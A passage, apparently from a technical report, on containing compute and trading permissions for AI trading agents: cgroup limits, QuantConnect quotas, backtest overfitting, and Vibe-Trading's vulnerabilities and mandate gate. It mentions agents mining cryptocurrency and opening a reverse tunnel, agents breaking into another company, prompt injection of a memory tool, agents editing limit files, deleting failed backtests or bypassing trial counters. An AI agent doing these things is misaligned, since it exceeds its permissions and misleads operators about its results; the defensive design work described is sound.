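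Such training may make mining rarer, but an operator can't rely on it to cap GPU use at a fixed amount, which the operating system can do.

### How Linux limits a group of processes

On Linux, the usual tool is the control group, a set of processes with shared limits. According to Heo's *Control Group v2* (2015), the official reference, any process that a script starts joins the script's group, so a script can't get around a limit by starting more processes. Groups can be nested, and an inner group can't exceed the outer group's limits.

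Each limit is a value in a small file that container software such as Docker writes for the operator. The generated code must not have permission to change these files, or it could raise its own limits.

A CPU quota limits how much processor time a group can use in each period. The file `cpu.max` sets it with two numbers in microseconds. For example, `200000 100000` allows 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, the full use of two CPUs. When the group has used its share, the kernel pauses it until the next period. The quota doesn't limit total processor time, so a script can stay within it and run forever.

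When a group of processes reaches its memory ceiling, `memory.max`, the kernel first tries to free memory, for example by dropping cached files. If that isn't enough, it kills a process in the group. If that process is one of 32 workers, the rest of the script might wait forever for its results. The `memory.oom.group` setting makes the kernel kill the whole group instead. A softer limit, `memory.high`, slows the group, which gives a monitoring program time to add memory or stop the job.

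When a sandbox reaches its process limit, `pids.max`, existing processes continue, but any attempt to start another fails with an error. This stops a fork bomb, a program that keeps copying itself until the machine can't start anything else. The limit also counts threads, the parallel strands of work within a process. If 32 workers each load a numerical library that starts 32 threads, the total is 1,024, so a limit of 500 would break a harmless script.

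A supervisor outside the sandbox has to enforce a wall-clock timeout, because control groups don't set a deadline. This timeout counts elapsed time whether or not the script is calculating. At the deadline, the supervisor writes `1` to `cgroup.kill`, and the kernel kills every process in the group, including any that start in the meantime. The supervisor can also read the group's total processor time from `cpu.stat` and stop the job when its budget runs out. It needs both checks, because a script that waits forever for a reply uses almost no processor time but still holds its memory.

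Disk limits also come in two kinds, one for speed and one for space. The setting `io.max` delays reads and writes that come too fast. To limit space, the operator can give the sandbox a disk of fixed size, so that writes fail when it is full. Pigment's scripts can write only to temporary folders in memory, and the kernel counts those files toward the memory ceiling.

A program reaches a GPU through a device file. The operator can attach a small program to the control group to allow or deny each attempt to open a device file. A script that is denied access can't mine on the GPU, though it can still mine slowly on ordinary processors. Control groups can also cap GPU memory on some hardware, but not GPU computing time, so the operator has to limit that by assigning a number of GPUs and a deadline. For example, a script given one GPU for 30 minutes can use at most half a GPU-hour.

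### Applying the limits to the pairs test

These would be reasonable settings for a first run of the pairs test:

| Limit | Setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPU quota | 2 CPUs | The kernel slows the script |
| Memory ceiling | 2 GB | The kernel kills the script |
| Process count | 64 | New processes fail to start |
| Wall-clock timeout | 10 minutes | The supervisor kills the whole group |
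| Disk space | 1 GB | Writes fail |
| GPUs | None | The kernel refuses access |

Two CPUs provide 1,200 CPU-seconds in ten minutes. At 0.05 seconds per test, that is enough for 24,000 tests, or all 20 settings for 1,200 pairs. This is about 1% of the full search, which would take more than 17 hours on two CPUs.

Starting more workers doesn't help. A CPU quota doesn't hide the host's other cores, so a script may detect 32 cores and start 32 workers. Together they use up their 200 milliseconds of processor time in about 6 milliseconds, and the kernel then pauses them for the rest of the 100-millisecond period. The script completes no more tests than two workers would, but it needs memory for 32. The harness should therefore tell the agent how many CPUs its quota allows.

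A script that times out loses any unsaved results. Saving after every 1,000 tests limits the loss to 50 CPU-seconds of work. The harness should also tell the model which limit ended the run. A process killed for using too much memory usually leaves no Python error message, so the model may treat the failure as random and run the same script again.

A short run can hide a memory problem. A script that keeps ten years of daily results needs about 20 KB per test, so after 24,000 tests it has used less than half a gigabyte. In the full search with a 16 GB limit, the kernel would kill it after roughly 790,000 tests and 11 CPU-hours. The file `memory.peak` records the highest memory use during a run. An agent can compare the peaks of two short runs of different lengths to estimate what the full job needs.

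Per-run limits also leave the task's total compute uncapped. The agent could finish the search in 104 runs of ten minutes each, and nothing in the table would stop it from starting another thousand. The 40 CPU-hour budget suggested earlier for this job is enough for 120 such runs. To enforce it, the harness has to add up the processor time from every run and block the 121st.

### Agents use resources unevenly

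A fixed limit works best when a job's resource needs are steady. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentCgroup* that coding agents' needs aren't steady. They ran Claude Code without resource limits on 111 programming tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, and on 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, recording processor and memory use every second.

The processors were mostly idle, with average use of 8% of one core for GLM and 13% for Haiku. Memory use varied much more. The agent software itself needed about 185 MB, and commands such as running a test suite raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB on one task to about 4 GB on another, which averaged only 264 MB. The paper's headline figure, a peak 15.4 times the average, comes from that second task, which was the most extreme and not typical.

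Past runs were also a poor guide to later ones. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the model solved it differently each time.

For the most extreme task, a 4 GB ceiling would leave more than 90% of the memory unused on average, and a machine with 128 GB could reserve that much for only 32 sandboxes. A ceiling near the average would kill the task at its first burst of memory use. This would have been especially damaging in the study's setup because the agent ran in the same container as its commands, so killing the container would also have destroyed the agent's record of its work. If the harness keeps the agent outside the sandbox and puts only the script inside, as Pigment does, a kill ends only that script.

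Zheng and colleagues built a tool that gives each command its own control group inside the agent's group. The agent can say beforehand whether a command will need a lot of memory. If the kernel kills the command anyway, the agent gets a message giving its peak memory use and suggesting that the agent try something smaller. When memory runs short, the tool slows less important work before it kills anything.

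One test ran three recorded workloads that together needed 1,233 MB of memory on a machine with 1,100 MB available. The kernel killed one of them without the tool, and all three finished with it. This was a small test on replayed recordings with a modified kernel, and it didn't show whether a live agent makes good use of the messages.

Trading research differs in that the pairs test is more likely to run short of processor time than memory, because it keeps every processor busy for as long as it runs. But the same agent will also run many small scripts that load a file or check a date. The operator can set a low default limit for each script, rather than one limit that fits the largest job, and require the agent to request more when it needs it, with an estimate from a short run.

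Repeated attempts also need a limit. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case it ran the command 56 times in a row. Rerunning a test after changing the code is often reasonable, but 56 full runs of the ten-minute pairs job would use almost 19 CPU-hours, nearly half the budget, and might test the same 1,200 pairs every time.

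### Limiting what the computing is for

None of these limits can distinguish mining from a backtest. If a script uses 1,200 CPU-seconds for mining, `cpu.stat` shows the same total as it would after 24,000 tests. The pairs search needs about 35 of its 40 CPU-hours, so an agent could finish the search, mine for the other five and stay within its budget. A GPU quota at Alibaba would have reduced the loss, but the agent could still have mined within the quota.

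Network rules do more to limit what the GPUs can be used for. A mining program has to fetch current work from a cryptocurrency network and send back its results, so without a connection it uses electricity but earns nothing. The reverse tunnel also needed an outgoing connection, but a backtest on saved prices doesn't need one.

A script without a network connection can still waste its whole compute budget on calculations nobody wanted. To detect this, the operator needs a usage record for each job, listing its task, code, CPU time, GPU time, peak memory and any refused connections. Someone can then compare the record with what the job should have needed. A run of 24,000 pairs tests should take about 1,200 CPU-seconds and no GPU time. If it used 5,000 CPU-seconds or tried to open a GPU, a person should look at the code. The cause may only be a slow script, but the Alibaba researchers used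 this kind of comparison to trace their unexplained traffic to an agent.

The supervisor should keep these records outside the sandbox, where generated code can't edit them. Haldar argued for the same separation, and for ordinary network monitoring of sandboxes, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, written after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A record may go unread for hours after the job has finished, and until someone reads it, the quota limits how much computing misuse can consume.

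## QuantConnect's compute quotas: dividing processor time among backtests and agents

Control groups can stop one script from using all of a machine's resources, but a company with many customers also has to decide which work runs on which machine, and whether an agent's research may slow down a strategy that is trading real money. QuantConnect handles much of this by renting out a different type of machine, which it calls a node, for each kind of work.

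### Four kinds of machine

QuantConnect sells nodes for backtests, research notebooks, live trading and agents. These are the sizes:

| Work | Smallest node | Largest node without a GPU | Node with a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtests | 2 cores, 8 GB | 8 cores, 16 GB | 4 cores, 16 GB, a third of a GPU |
| Research notebooks | 1 core, 4 GB | 8 cores, 16 GB | 4 cores, 16 GB, a third of a GPU |
| Live trading | 1 core, 0.5 GB | 2 cores, 4 GB | 8 cores, 16 GB, half a GPU |
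| Agents | 1 core, 1 GB | 16 cores, 32 GB | None listed |

The agent sizes come from a May 2026 version of QuantConnect's documentation, which also lists a middle size, A4-8, with 4 cores and 8 GB of memory. QuantConnect now calls the middle size A4-12 on another page, so its memory may have increased to 12 GB.

The largest agent node can run 16 agents, which leaves each agent with one core and 2 GB. That is enough to run the loop of model and tool calls, but the heavy calculations run on other nodes. An agent uses a research node to run a notebook and a backtest node when it submits a backtest.

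The number of nodes depends on the client's plan. Quant Researcher, the cheapest paid plan, allows two backtest nodes, one research node, two live nodes and two agent nodes. Everyone in an organisation shares its nodes, and each backtest occupies one, so an agent with a long job can keep a colleague waiting. A backtest takes the fastest available node unless someone chooses another. The published agent tools can read which nodes are available but can't select one, so the client should choose the node before the agent starts.

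An agent can also submit an optimisation, a single job that runs a backtest for each combination of parameter settings. Optimisations don't use the client's backtest nodes, so node limits don't apply to them, and QuantConnect advertises that they can launch "thousands of backtests in parallel". Clients buy credit for optimisations, so the credit balance acts as a cap unless the client turns on automatic reloading.

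### Why live trading has its own machines

Waiting an hour for a processor doesn't change a backtest's result, but it may cause a live strategy to sell at a very different price. If both ran on one machine, an agent could start eight backtest workers while prices were falling and slow down the program closing a position.

QuantConnect's *Deployment* guide for live trading requires a separate node for every live strategy. These nodes can be small because live prices arrive at the market's speed. A backtest receives its data roughly 100,000 times faster and keeps much of it in memory to do so. QuantConnect estimates that a live strategy needs about 5 MB of memory for each stock it follows, so following all 500 stocks in the pairs example would take about 2.5 GB and need the 4 GB node.

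Many strategies use a machine-learning model that needs regular retraining. On a live node, this training can still compete with trading for processor time, since both often run on a single core. QuantConnect's *Training Models* recommends training when the market is closed, because the processor is busy with incoming prices during market hours. The guide's sample code also skips the rest of the trading function while the model trains. If an agent copies this code and puts its exit rules in the skipped part, the strategy can't use them to sell until the training finishes.

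Killing a backtest at a deadline wastes some computing, but a live strategy that is killed leaves its positions open with no program managing them. Clients can therefore set live strategies to restart automatically after a crash, with up to five attempts. A strategy qualifies only if it had been running for at least five minutes, so one that crashes on a bug in its first minute doesn't keep restarting.

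### Time limits for each step

Platforms limited the time of trading code long before agents wrote it. Quantopian, a research platform that later shut down its community site, had separate limits for each stage of a simulated day. One of its employees listed them in a reply to David, in *Resource limits in algorithm backtest?*, a thread on the company's forum:

- preparation before the market opens: 5 minutes
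- each minute of prices: 50 seconds
- the whole backtest: 2 hours

The employee also advised David, who was planning an academic project, to stay under 4 GB of memory in research notebooks. The 50-second limit was useful in practice because a strategy that met it for every simulated minute could probably keep up with live prices, which arrive once a minute.

QuantConnect's limits are looser. A strategy normally has 10 minutes to process each step of the simulation, and QuantConnect's *Deployment* guide for backtests caps the whole run at 12 hours. The step limit stops an infinite loop after 10 minutes, so it doesn't occupy the node for half a day. But a strategy that occasionally spends five minutes on one minute of prices can pass this limit and then fall behind in live trading. An agent should therefore check the slowest step as well as the total time before it recommends a strategy.

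If the pairs search could use all eight cores of the largest backtest node, at 0.05 seconds per test, it would take about 4.3 hours, well within the 12-hour limit. But if it ran as a single step, it would stop after 10 minutes with less than 4% of the tests done. Spreading the search over 30 simulated days would cut each step to just under nine minutes, so the job could finish.

### The training allowance

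Training a model can legitimately take longer than 10 minutes. For this, QuantConnect has a `train` function, which draws on an allowance of extra minutes that slowly refills.

Let C be the tank's capacity in minutes and r the number of minutes it regains per day. The first 10 minutes of a session are free, so a session of T minutes lowers the balance by:

max(0, T − 10)

After d days without a long session, a balance of b has grown to:

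min(C, b + r × d)

A session can last at most 10 minutes plus the current balance. On the B4-12 node, which has four cores and 12 GB of memory, the balance is capped at 60 minutes (C) and regains 10 minutes a day (r). A 25-minute session uses 15 minutes of the balance, so four in quick succession empty it, and regaining enough for another 25-minute session takes a day and a half. One 20-minute session a day can continue indefinitely because it uses only the 10 minutes regained daily. So can one 70-minute session a week, because the balance refills completely in six days.

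| Backtest node | Capacity (minutes) | Refill (minutes per day) | Longest session from a full tank | Longest session every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-MICRO (free) | 20 | 1 | 30 minutes | 11 minutes |
| B2-8 | 30 | 5 | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| B4-12 | 60 | 10 | 70 minutes | 20 minutes |
| B8-16 | 90 | 15 | 100 minutes | 25 minutes |

This design suits research better than a fixed daily limit because long training sessions tend to be occasional. But an agent might avoid using the allowance without meaning to, by splitting its training into short sessions. Three sessions of a little over eight minutes do as much training as one of 25 minutes but use none of the allowance. If a model can save its progress between sessions, the allowance hardly restricts it, and only the 12-hour limit remains.

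The tank refills in real time, not simulated time. Suppose a backtest covers five years on a B4-12 node and retrains a model every quarter, for 15 minutes each time. Each session draws 5 minutes from the tank, so the first 12 use up the full 60. By then the backtest has simulated three years, but only about three hours have passed in the real world, and the tank has regained little more than a minute. The backtest fails at the thirteenth session. In live trading, the tank would have three months to refill between sessions, far more than it needs, so the failure doesn't show that the strategy needs too much computing to run live.

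An agent may not work out the allowance from the error message. A customer, Zc, used `train` and got an error that the program had taken "longer than 10 minutes on a single time loop", although the same message listed the elapsed time as 3.0 minutes. Derek Melchin of QuantConnect explained the allowance, which was 30 minutes in that case. A 15-minute session would use 5 minutes of it, so six such sessions would use it up.

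That arithmetic agrees with the formula, but it doesn't explain the error, since a three-minute session shouldn't count against the quota. Another customer in the thread, Cole S, reported getting less time with `train` than without it. Melchin asked for a backtest that reproduced the problem, but no explanation follows in the thread. The software at the time may not have followed the published rule exactly. An agent that hits such an error should time a few sessions before it rewrites the model to be faster.

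People who run QuantConnect's software on their own computers get a default capacity of 120 minutes and regain about 17 minutes a day. They can raise both to practically unlimited values in a settings file. If an agent can edit that file, these limits no longer constrain the agent.

### Limits on the agent itself

An agent also uses up tokens, which its language model reads and writes. QuantConnect's free agent node allows 100,000 a month, according to the company's *Assistants Agent Teams for Systematic Research*. That isn't much, because the model rereads the conversation at every turn. If input tokens count towards the cap, an agent with a 10,000-token conversation would reach it in about ten turns.

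Paid agent nodes have a fixed price and no token cap. QuantConnect argues that this makes costs predictable for clients and gives the company an incentive to make its agents efficient. The argument is fair while QuantConnect pays for the model, but it is weaker for clients who connect their own account with a model provider, because they pay for any wasted tokens themselves. Those clients can limit the number of turns the agent takes in each run.

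QuantConnect limited use of its coding assistant, Mia, in dollars instead. In January 2026, QuantConnect's *Strategy Development* listed $5 of AI use for community members and $10, $30 or $75 for clients with a paid support plan. The budget replenished over a rolling month rather than resetting on the first of each month.

A token budget does little to limit processor time. Submitting a backtest may take only a few hundred tokens, but the backtest can run for 12 hours. An agent can also waste many tokens while using almost no processor time, by repeatedly checking whether a job has finished. If a backtest takes four hours and the agent checks it every 30 seconds, it makes 480 checks. If the model reads 20,000 tokens each time, the checks use 9.6 million tokens.

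To prevent this, QuantConnect uses the backtest tool's description to instruct the model to sleep after submitting a job and not to poll, and the harness wakes the agent when the result is ready. If the model polls anyway, the harness detects the loop and ends it. The harness also caps the output of each turn, which limits how long the model can reason before acting.

Agents that connect from a client's own computer need a paid agent node, and each project they work on occupies one. If the node is still starting, the agent receives an error with instructions to try again in a few seconds, and that works. If other work occupies all the nodes, retrying fails until one is free, which can take hours. A harness should handle these two errors differently rather than let the model decide whether to retry.

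Another control stops bad backtests early. QuantConnect's results analyser also works while a backtest is running. It warns the agent if, for example:

- the account has fallen to zero or below
- the strategy has gone several days without any change in its value
- the backtest processes fewer than 40,000 data points per second
- its recent speed is less than half its initial speed
- it has more than an hour left at the current pace

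An empty account is a good reason to stop, since the remaining years can't add anything. The last warning needs more judgement, because the pairs search takes over four hours even when it works, and an agent that stopped at every such warning would never finish it. The agent should compare the running time with its estimate from a short run, and stop only if the job is much slower than expected.

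### Paying by the second

Scalar Field, a company that hosts trading agents, charges by usage instead of renting out nodes at a fixed price. Singh (2026), in *The Agentic ETF*, describes a single credit system that covers everything, including data services and alerts. Running an agent costs a fixed rate per second, and the price of a model call depends on the model and the number of tokens. Singh argues that trading needs this kind of accounting because a runaway loop costs money directly. The paper comes from Scalar Field's own research group and does not test whether the billing reduces waste.

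At a hypothetical rate of a tenth of a cent per second, the pairs search on one core would cost about $125, and the version with 200 settings per pair would cost about $1,250. On a fixed-price node, both cost the same, but the larger one takes longer. Billing by the second therefore gives the client a reason to ask whether the extra settings are worth paying for, and an unexpectedly large charge may be the first sign of a bug.

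But charging for compute doesn't by itself limit how much an agent uses. An agent that gets stuck on Friday at 6 p.m. would run up another $216 by Monday at 6 a.m. at the invented rate, unless the balance ran out or someone had set a ceiling. On a fixed-price node, the bill wouldn't grow, but the agent could keep the node busy all weekend. In both cases, the operator needs a maximum for each task.

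### Why more backtests can make a result less reliable

The limits described so far address only the cost of computing. In trading research, extra computing can also make the results worse, because it lets an agent try more strategies and keep the luckiest.

Researchers often score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns vary. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will be above or below zero by chance. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is about 1 for an annual Sharpe ratio measured over one year of data. Over ten years it is about 0.32, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of years.

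David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, who work on the mathematics of backtests, published an approximate formula for the best score to expect among N independent, worthless strategies:

Expected best ≈ σ × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

σ is the standard error, and γ and e are constants of about 0.577 and 2.718. Z(p) is the value that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable stays below with probability p. For 1,000 strategies and a standard error of 1, the two Z values are 3.09 and 3.38. The formula then gives 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or a Sharpe ratio of about 3.3, which would delight many investors even though all 1,000 strategies are worthless.

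| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best score, one year of data | Expected best score, ten years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 2,495,000 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The best score rises quickly over the first hundred or so attempts and slowly after that, so an agent can fool its user without a huge compute budget. At 0.05 seconds per test, 1,000 tests take 50 seconds on one core, well within every time limit described above.

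The table also suggests a better use for spare computing time. Testing one strategy on ten years of data instead of one year reduces the role of luck, while testing more strategies increases it. An agent with hours left in its budget could therefore test its best candidate on other periods, in other markets or with higher trading costs, as long as it reports all the results.

People had this problem long before agents did, but they worked more slowly. According to another user in the Quantopian thread, users there had to start each backtest by hand, changing a parameter and clicking a button. An agent isn't slowed by this manual work. QuantConnect's free plan includes unlimited backtesting, and even with a 20-second delay before each backtest, an agent could run more than 4,000 short ones a day.

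QuantConnect's analyser has some checks for luck. One tests whether the daily returns differ from zero by more than chance would usually produce. Another builds many alternative histories from blocks of past data and warns the agent if the actual return beats more than 90% of them. A third warns when a strategy has more than ten numeric parameters, because a strategy with many parameters can fit the past too closely.

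These checks help judge a single backtest, but as QuantConnect describes them, none adjusts for the number of earlier backtests. The test of daily returns uses a 5% threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 worthless strategies would pass it. If the agent reports only its best result, that result will almost certainly be one of those 50.

QuantConnect also stops backtests at the start of a hold-out period, a stretch of recent data that it reserves for a later check. The check is fair if the strategy was chosen without this data and is tested on it only once. If the agent tests its best 1,000 strategies on the hold-out data and keeps the winner, the check is no longer fair because the agent has used the data to choose the strategy.

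### Counting trials as well as CPU time

CPU time is a poor measure of how many strategies an agent has tried. A 12-hour backtest on an eight-core node can use 96 CPU-hours and count as one trial, while a thousand tests of pairs use less than one CPU-minute. An operator who records only CPU time would worry about the backtest and overlook the pair tests, which are much more likely to produce a false discovery.

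The usage record for each job should therefore include the number of strategies and settings it tested, the period of data it used and the spread of the scores, which gives an estimate of σ in the formula. One example agent in QuantConnect's documentation already calculates a similar figure. Every week it runs an optimisation, then calculates and stores the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the settings.

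The number of backtests on the platform can understate how many tests an agent ran. One notebook can run all 2,495,000 pairs tests and appear as a single job. QuantConnect's agents also have a tool that permanently deletes backtests, recommended in its description for cleaning up old runs. An agent could use it to delete 999 failures and leave one success without intending to deceive anyone. The count must also include runs that the agent stopped early, since it may have stopped them because they were losing money.

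QuantConnect also advises clients to assume that an agent has no memory of earlier runs. It offers a memory file for each project, but agents can edit that file, and several copies of an agent may be working at once. A better arrangement is for the harness to provide the function that tests a strategy and to add one to a counter outside the sandbox each time the function is called. An agent that writes its own test function can still bypass the counter. The operator can catch some of these cases by comparing the count with the CPU time, since 1,200 CPU-seconds for a single recorded pairs test would suggest that other tests went unrecorded.

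The count of trials will never be exact, because trials are rarely independent. Testing a pair with 60 days of history and again with 61 gives almost the same result, so counting both overstates the effect of luck. Pairs that share a stock also tend to do well or badly together. The count can also be too low. A model may suggest a strategy because it learned during training that the strategy had worked, and the count leaves out the attempts other people made before they published it.

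Even a rough count of the trials can change the conclusion. Suppose an agent reports a pair with a Sharpe ratio of 1.4 over ten years. If this was the only strategy anyone tested, the score is strong evidence, because it is more than four standard errors above zero. If it was the best result of the full search, the expected best score from luck alone is about 1.6. Counting the 20 settings for each pair as a single trial leaves 124,750 trials, and the expected best score is still about 1.4.

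## Vibe-Trading: keeping analysis code away from live trading permissions

Vibe-Trading, an open-source trading agent from the University of Hong Kong, researches markets, writes strategies and backtests them. The same program can also run shell commands and, if the user connects a broker, place orders.

Vibe-Trading added live trading late, first for Robinhood on 29 May 2026 and then for five more brokers on 2 June, according to the June version of the project's documentation, *Vibe-Trading* (HKUDS, 2026). To turn it on, the user grants a trading mandate, a recorded permission that sets what the agent may trade, how much and until when. HKUDS, the group behind the project, called live trading experimental and had not verified it against a real broker account.

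A late-November version of HKUDS's *Vibe-Trading* (2026) lists 20 brokers, eight of which accept live orders. With some brokers, software can't reliably tell a practice account from a real one, so Vibe-Trading sensibly blocks all live orders there.

On 30 June, about a month after Vibe-Trading added live trading, the security company VulnCheck published four vulnerabilities in it. HKUDS had fixed them in version 0.1.10, released 11 days earlier.

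### The four vulnerabilities

The scores below use two versions of CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities that runs from 0 to 10.

| Vulnerability | What it allowed | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-58169 | Running commands on the host | 7.7 (high) | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-58170 | Forging a live trading mandate | 7.2 (high) | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-58173 | Writing text files outside the agent's memory folder | 6.0 (medium) | 6.5 |
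| CVE-2026-58171 | Reading and overwriting run records outside their folder | 2.3 (low) | 4.2 |

The two versions rank different vulnerabilities as the worst. VulnCheck produced both scores for the top two, and NVD's *CVE-2026-58170 Detail* (2026) has no independent score for the forged mandate. VulnCheck's CVSS 4.0 ratings also count no harm to systems other than Vibe-Trading, although a forged mandate would do its damage in the user's brokerage account. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much money someone could lose.

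CVE-2026-58169 was a failure to separate web pages from the service that runs Vibe-Trading's agent. The browser interface gives the agent work through a server on the user's computer. The server could require a key, but it skipped this check for requests from the same computer and let those requests use the shell. Code from every site the user visits also runs on that computer, in the browser. VulnCheck's *Vibe-Trading < 0.1.10* describes how a malicious page could therefore pass as the local user and run commands with the permissions of the account that ran the server. According to NVD, the page could also start the live trading program and change the agent's settings in a way that exposed its keys.

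In version 0.1.10, the server rejects requests that falsely appear to be local, and programs that connect through it get shell tools only if the user has explicitly turned those tools on.

According to OSV's *Vibe-Trading < 0.1.10* (2026), CVE-2026-58170 let someone with ordinary access to the service upload a file and have it accepted as a mandate, the file that defines what the agent may trade. The server used an identifier in the request to find a proposed mandate, but didn't check that the file was in the folder for proposals. It also skipped the check on limits if the file contained no upper limits, when it should have refused the mandate.

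OSV lists versions 0.1.4 to 0.1.9 as affected, but HKUDS added live trading only after 0.1.8, according to its release notes. The forged mandate therefore probably mattered only in 0.1.9, which was the current release for 18 days.

In both of the less severe vulnerabilities, the software built a file path from a name it had received without checking where the path led. OSV's *CVE-2026-58171* (2026) describes this flaw for the records of agent teams, and OSV's *CVE-2026-58173* (2026) describes it for the tool that saves the agent's memories. The model calls the memory tool, so a prompt injection might have been enough to misuse it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58173* (2026) notes that the tool could write only Markdown, a plain text format, which limits the damage, although agents also take instructions from text files.

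As of 13 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-58169* (2026) and *CVE-2026-58170* (2026) recorded no attacks using either of the two serious vulnerabilities and no public exploit code for them. This is only mildly reassuring, because many Vibe-Trading users run it on a personal computer, where an attack could easily go unnoticed.

### Why a sandbox would not have been enough

Suppose an agent runs the 500-stock pairs test in a microVM. A service on the host starts the microVM, copies in the prices and collects the results. If code inside the microVM can send commands to that service, it can make the service run a new task directly on the host. The microVM then no longer protects the host, even though no code has broken out of it. A web page that can send commands to the service can do the same from outside the sandbox.

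The mandate has the same weakness. A program that correctly checks every order against the mandate can still approve a $50,000 order if someone has replaced the mandate with one that allows it.

So each of these has to be out of reach of the code that the sandbox is meant to contain:

| What to keep out of reach | What generated code could do with it |
|---|---|
| The service that starts sandboxes | Run commands on the host, or start a sandbox with looser limits |
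| The mandate | Allow larger orders or more stocks |
| The switch that halts trading | Resume trading after the user has stopped it |
| The broker key | Send orders without passing any check |
| The log of orders | Delete the evidence |

Reading the mandate is harmless and even useful, since an agent that knows its limits wastes fewer proposals. Only writing to it is dangerous.

Running all of Vibe-Trading in a container solves part of the problem. HKUDS provides a Docker version that runs without administrator rights and, by default, accepts connections only from the same machine. If an attacker took over the server there, the user's personal files outside the container would be fairly safe. But the container's storage holds the uploads, backtests and broker settings, so the attacker would already have access to everything needed to trade. A trading agent therefore needs another boundary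 between its analysis and its orders.

### A fixed engine around replaceable code

Wu, Li and Huang (2026), in *Vibe-Trading*, published a paper in November that describes how the agent separates these jobs. The separation begins with the backtest, which they write as:

r = E(σ; θ, D)

Here σ is the strategy, the only part the agent may change. D is the market data, and θ is the set of recorded conditions, such as the period, the starting capital and the trading costs. The engine, E, works out the price at which each order would have been filled, subtracts the costs and calculates the result, r.

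An agent that writes both the strategy and the simulator can improve its results by accident. Suppose it rewrites a pairs strategy and the simulated yearly profit rises from 4% to 9%. The new version may choose better trades, or the agent may have left out a fee when it rewrote the code. If both versions run on the same engine with the same θ and D, the difference has to come from the strategy.

In early November, HKUDS changed when its engine buys the benchmark, the simple investment against which it compares a strategy. In an example with Apple shares, this change alone cut the strategy's reported advantage from 22.5% to 18.4%. Results are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the engine, and an error in the engine affects every strategy. HKUDS later compared backtests of two funds with an independent set of accounts, and all 346 simulated trades matched.

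The design also limits which numbers the agent may cite as evidence. A number must come from the engine's results for the run that the agent names. A file that the model wrote doesn't count, even if its contents are identical to the engine's results. Wu and colleagues tested this with 24 claims about two backtests. The full check accepted all eight true claims and rejected the other 16. A simpler check, which only looked for the number somewhere in either run, accepted all eight claims that cited a number from the wrong run.

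The simpler check would be nearly useless for the pairs test, because almost any plausible Sharpe ratio, rounded to two decimals, will appear among 2,495,000 results.

Some of these checks no longer block an answer. On 13 November, HKUDS changed the development version so that it no longer automatically removes unsupported numbers from research answers. The limits on live trading stayed in place.

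### Proposals and permissions

Under this design, the agent can only propose an order. A separate part of the program, the gate, compares the proposal with the mandate and decides whether it goes to the broker. The mandate belongs to one account, and the user might fill it in like this:

- Stocks: the 500 in the pairs search
- Largest order: $2,000
- Total exposure: $10,000
- Leverage (trading with borrowed money): none
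- Orders per day: 10
- Expiry: 31 December 2026

If the agent proposes a $3,000 order, the gate refuses it, even if the backtest was excellent and the strategy has done well for months in simulated trading. In Wu and colleagues' design, good results can't widen the agent's mandate; only the user can. This rule is useful because the agent may have picked the luckiest of 2.5 million tests.

The gate also checks whether the user has halted trading. QuantConnect, too, enforces its live-trading permission outside the model, but it does so by withholding tools. A mandate can instead distinguish between orders, allowing one for $1,500 and refusing one for $3,000.

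Checking orders one at a time can fail in pairs trading, where the agent buys one stock and bets against another. If the daily limit allows only one more order, the gate will approve the purchase and refuse the other half. The user then has a bet on one stock, which is riskier than the pair the agent tested. Wu and colleagues don't describe a rule for orders that belong together. A gate for pairs trading should accept both orders or neither, though the broker might still fill only one.

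*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports a test of a similar design called Authority-Inference Separation. The agent proposes a trade in a fixed format, and ordinary code checks the agent's identity, mandate and approvals. If these pass, the code issues a single-use token valid only for that exact trade, so nobody can alter an approved order or resend it.

| Design | Unauthorised actions accepted, of 36 |
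|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 36 |
| Agent has the rules in its prompt | 20 |
| Separate code decides | 0 |

The separated design also let through all eight legitimate trades. Eight is too few to tell how often such a system would block a legitimate trade, but the difference between 20 and zero strongly supports keeping the decision out of the model.

### When nobody knows whether an order went through

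Suppose the agent sends an order for $1,500 of shares and the connection drops before the broker replies. The broker may have bought the shares, or it may never have received the order. Binance's *General REST API Information* tells programmers not to treat a similar case, an error on the exchange's side, as a failure, because the order "could have been a success."

A program that treats no response as a failed order will send the order again. After three retries, the user could own $6,000 of the stock instead of $1,500. The mandate above wouldn't prevent this, because each order is under $2,000, the total is under $10,000 and there are fewer than ten orders. In LiveMACE, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same kind of mistake when its account data lagged behind its trades.

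Wu and colleagues therefore give orders a third status besides accepted and rejected, which they call unresolved. For the broker Alpaca, the process works like this:

1. The program saves the order with a unique identifier before it contacts the broker.
2. It sends the order with that identifier.
3. If no clear answer comes back, it marks the order as unresolved and doesn't send another.
4. It looks for the order in the broker's records and updates the status.

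The program saves the order before sending it so that a crash between the two steps can't leave a real order it has no record of. According to HKUDS's release notes, a contributor made this recovery work after a restart.

An order that is missing from the broker's records a second after a timeout may still be on its way, so the program has to wait and check again. Waiting can be expensive if the order was meant to sell a falling stock. But if the program sends a second sell order and both go through, the account may end up with a bet against the stock. When an urgent order stays unresolved, the program should alert the user, who can check the account directly.

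The gate may also approve an order based on an outdated balance if the user is trading in the broker's own app at the same time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Vibe-Trading's locks don't coordinate with every other program that uses the account.

### What the tests cover

Wu and colleagues ran 250 tests of the system's boundaries on 14 November and reported them with 812 earlier checks of its parts. All 1,062 passed. The table sorts each set separately by size, so entries in the same row don't correspond to each other.

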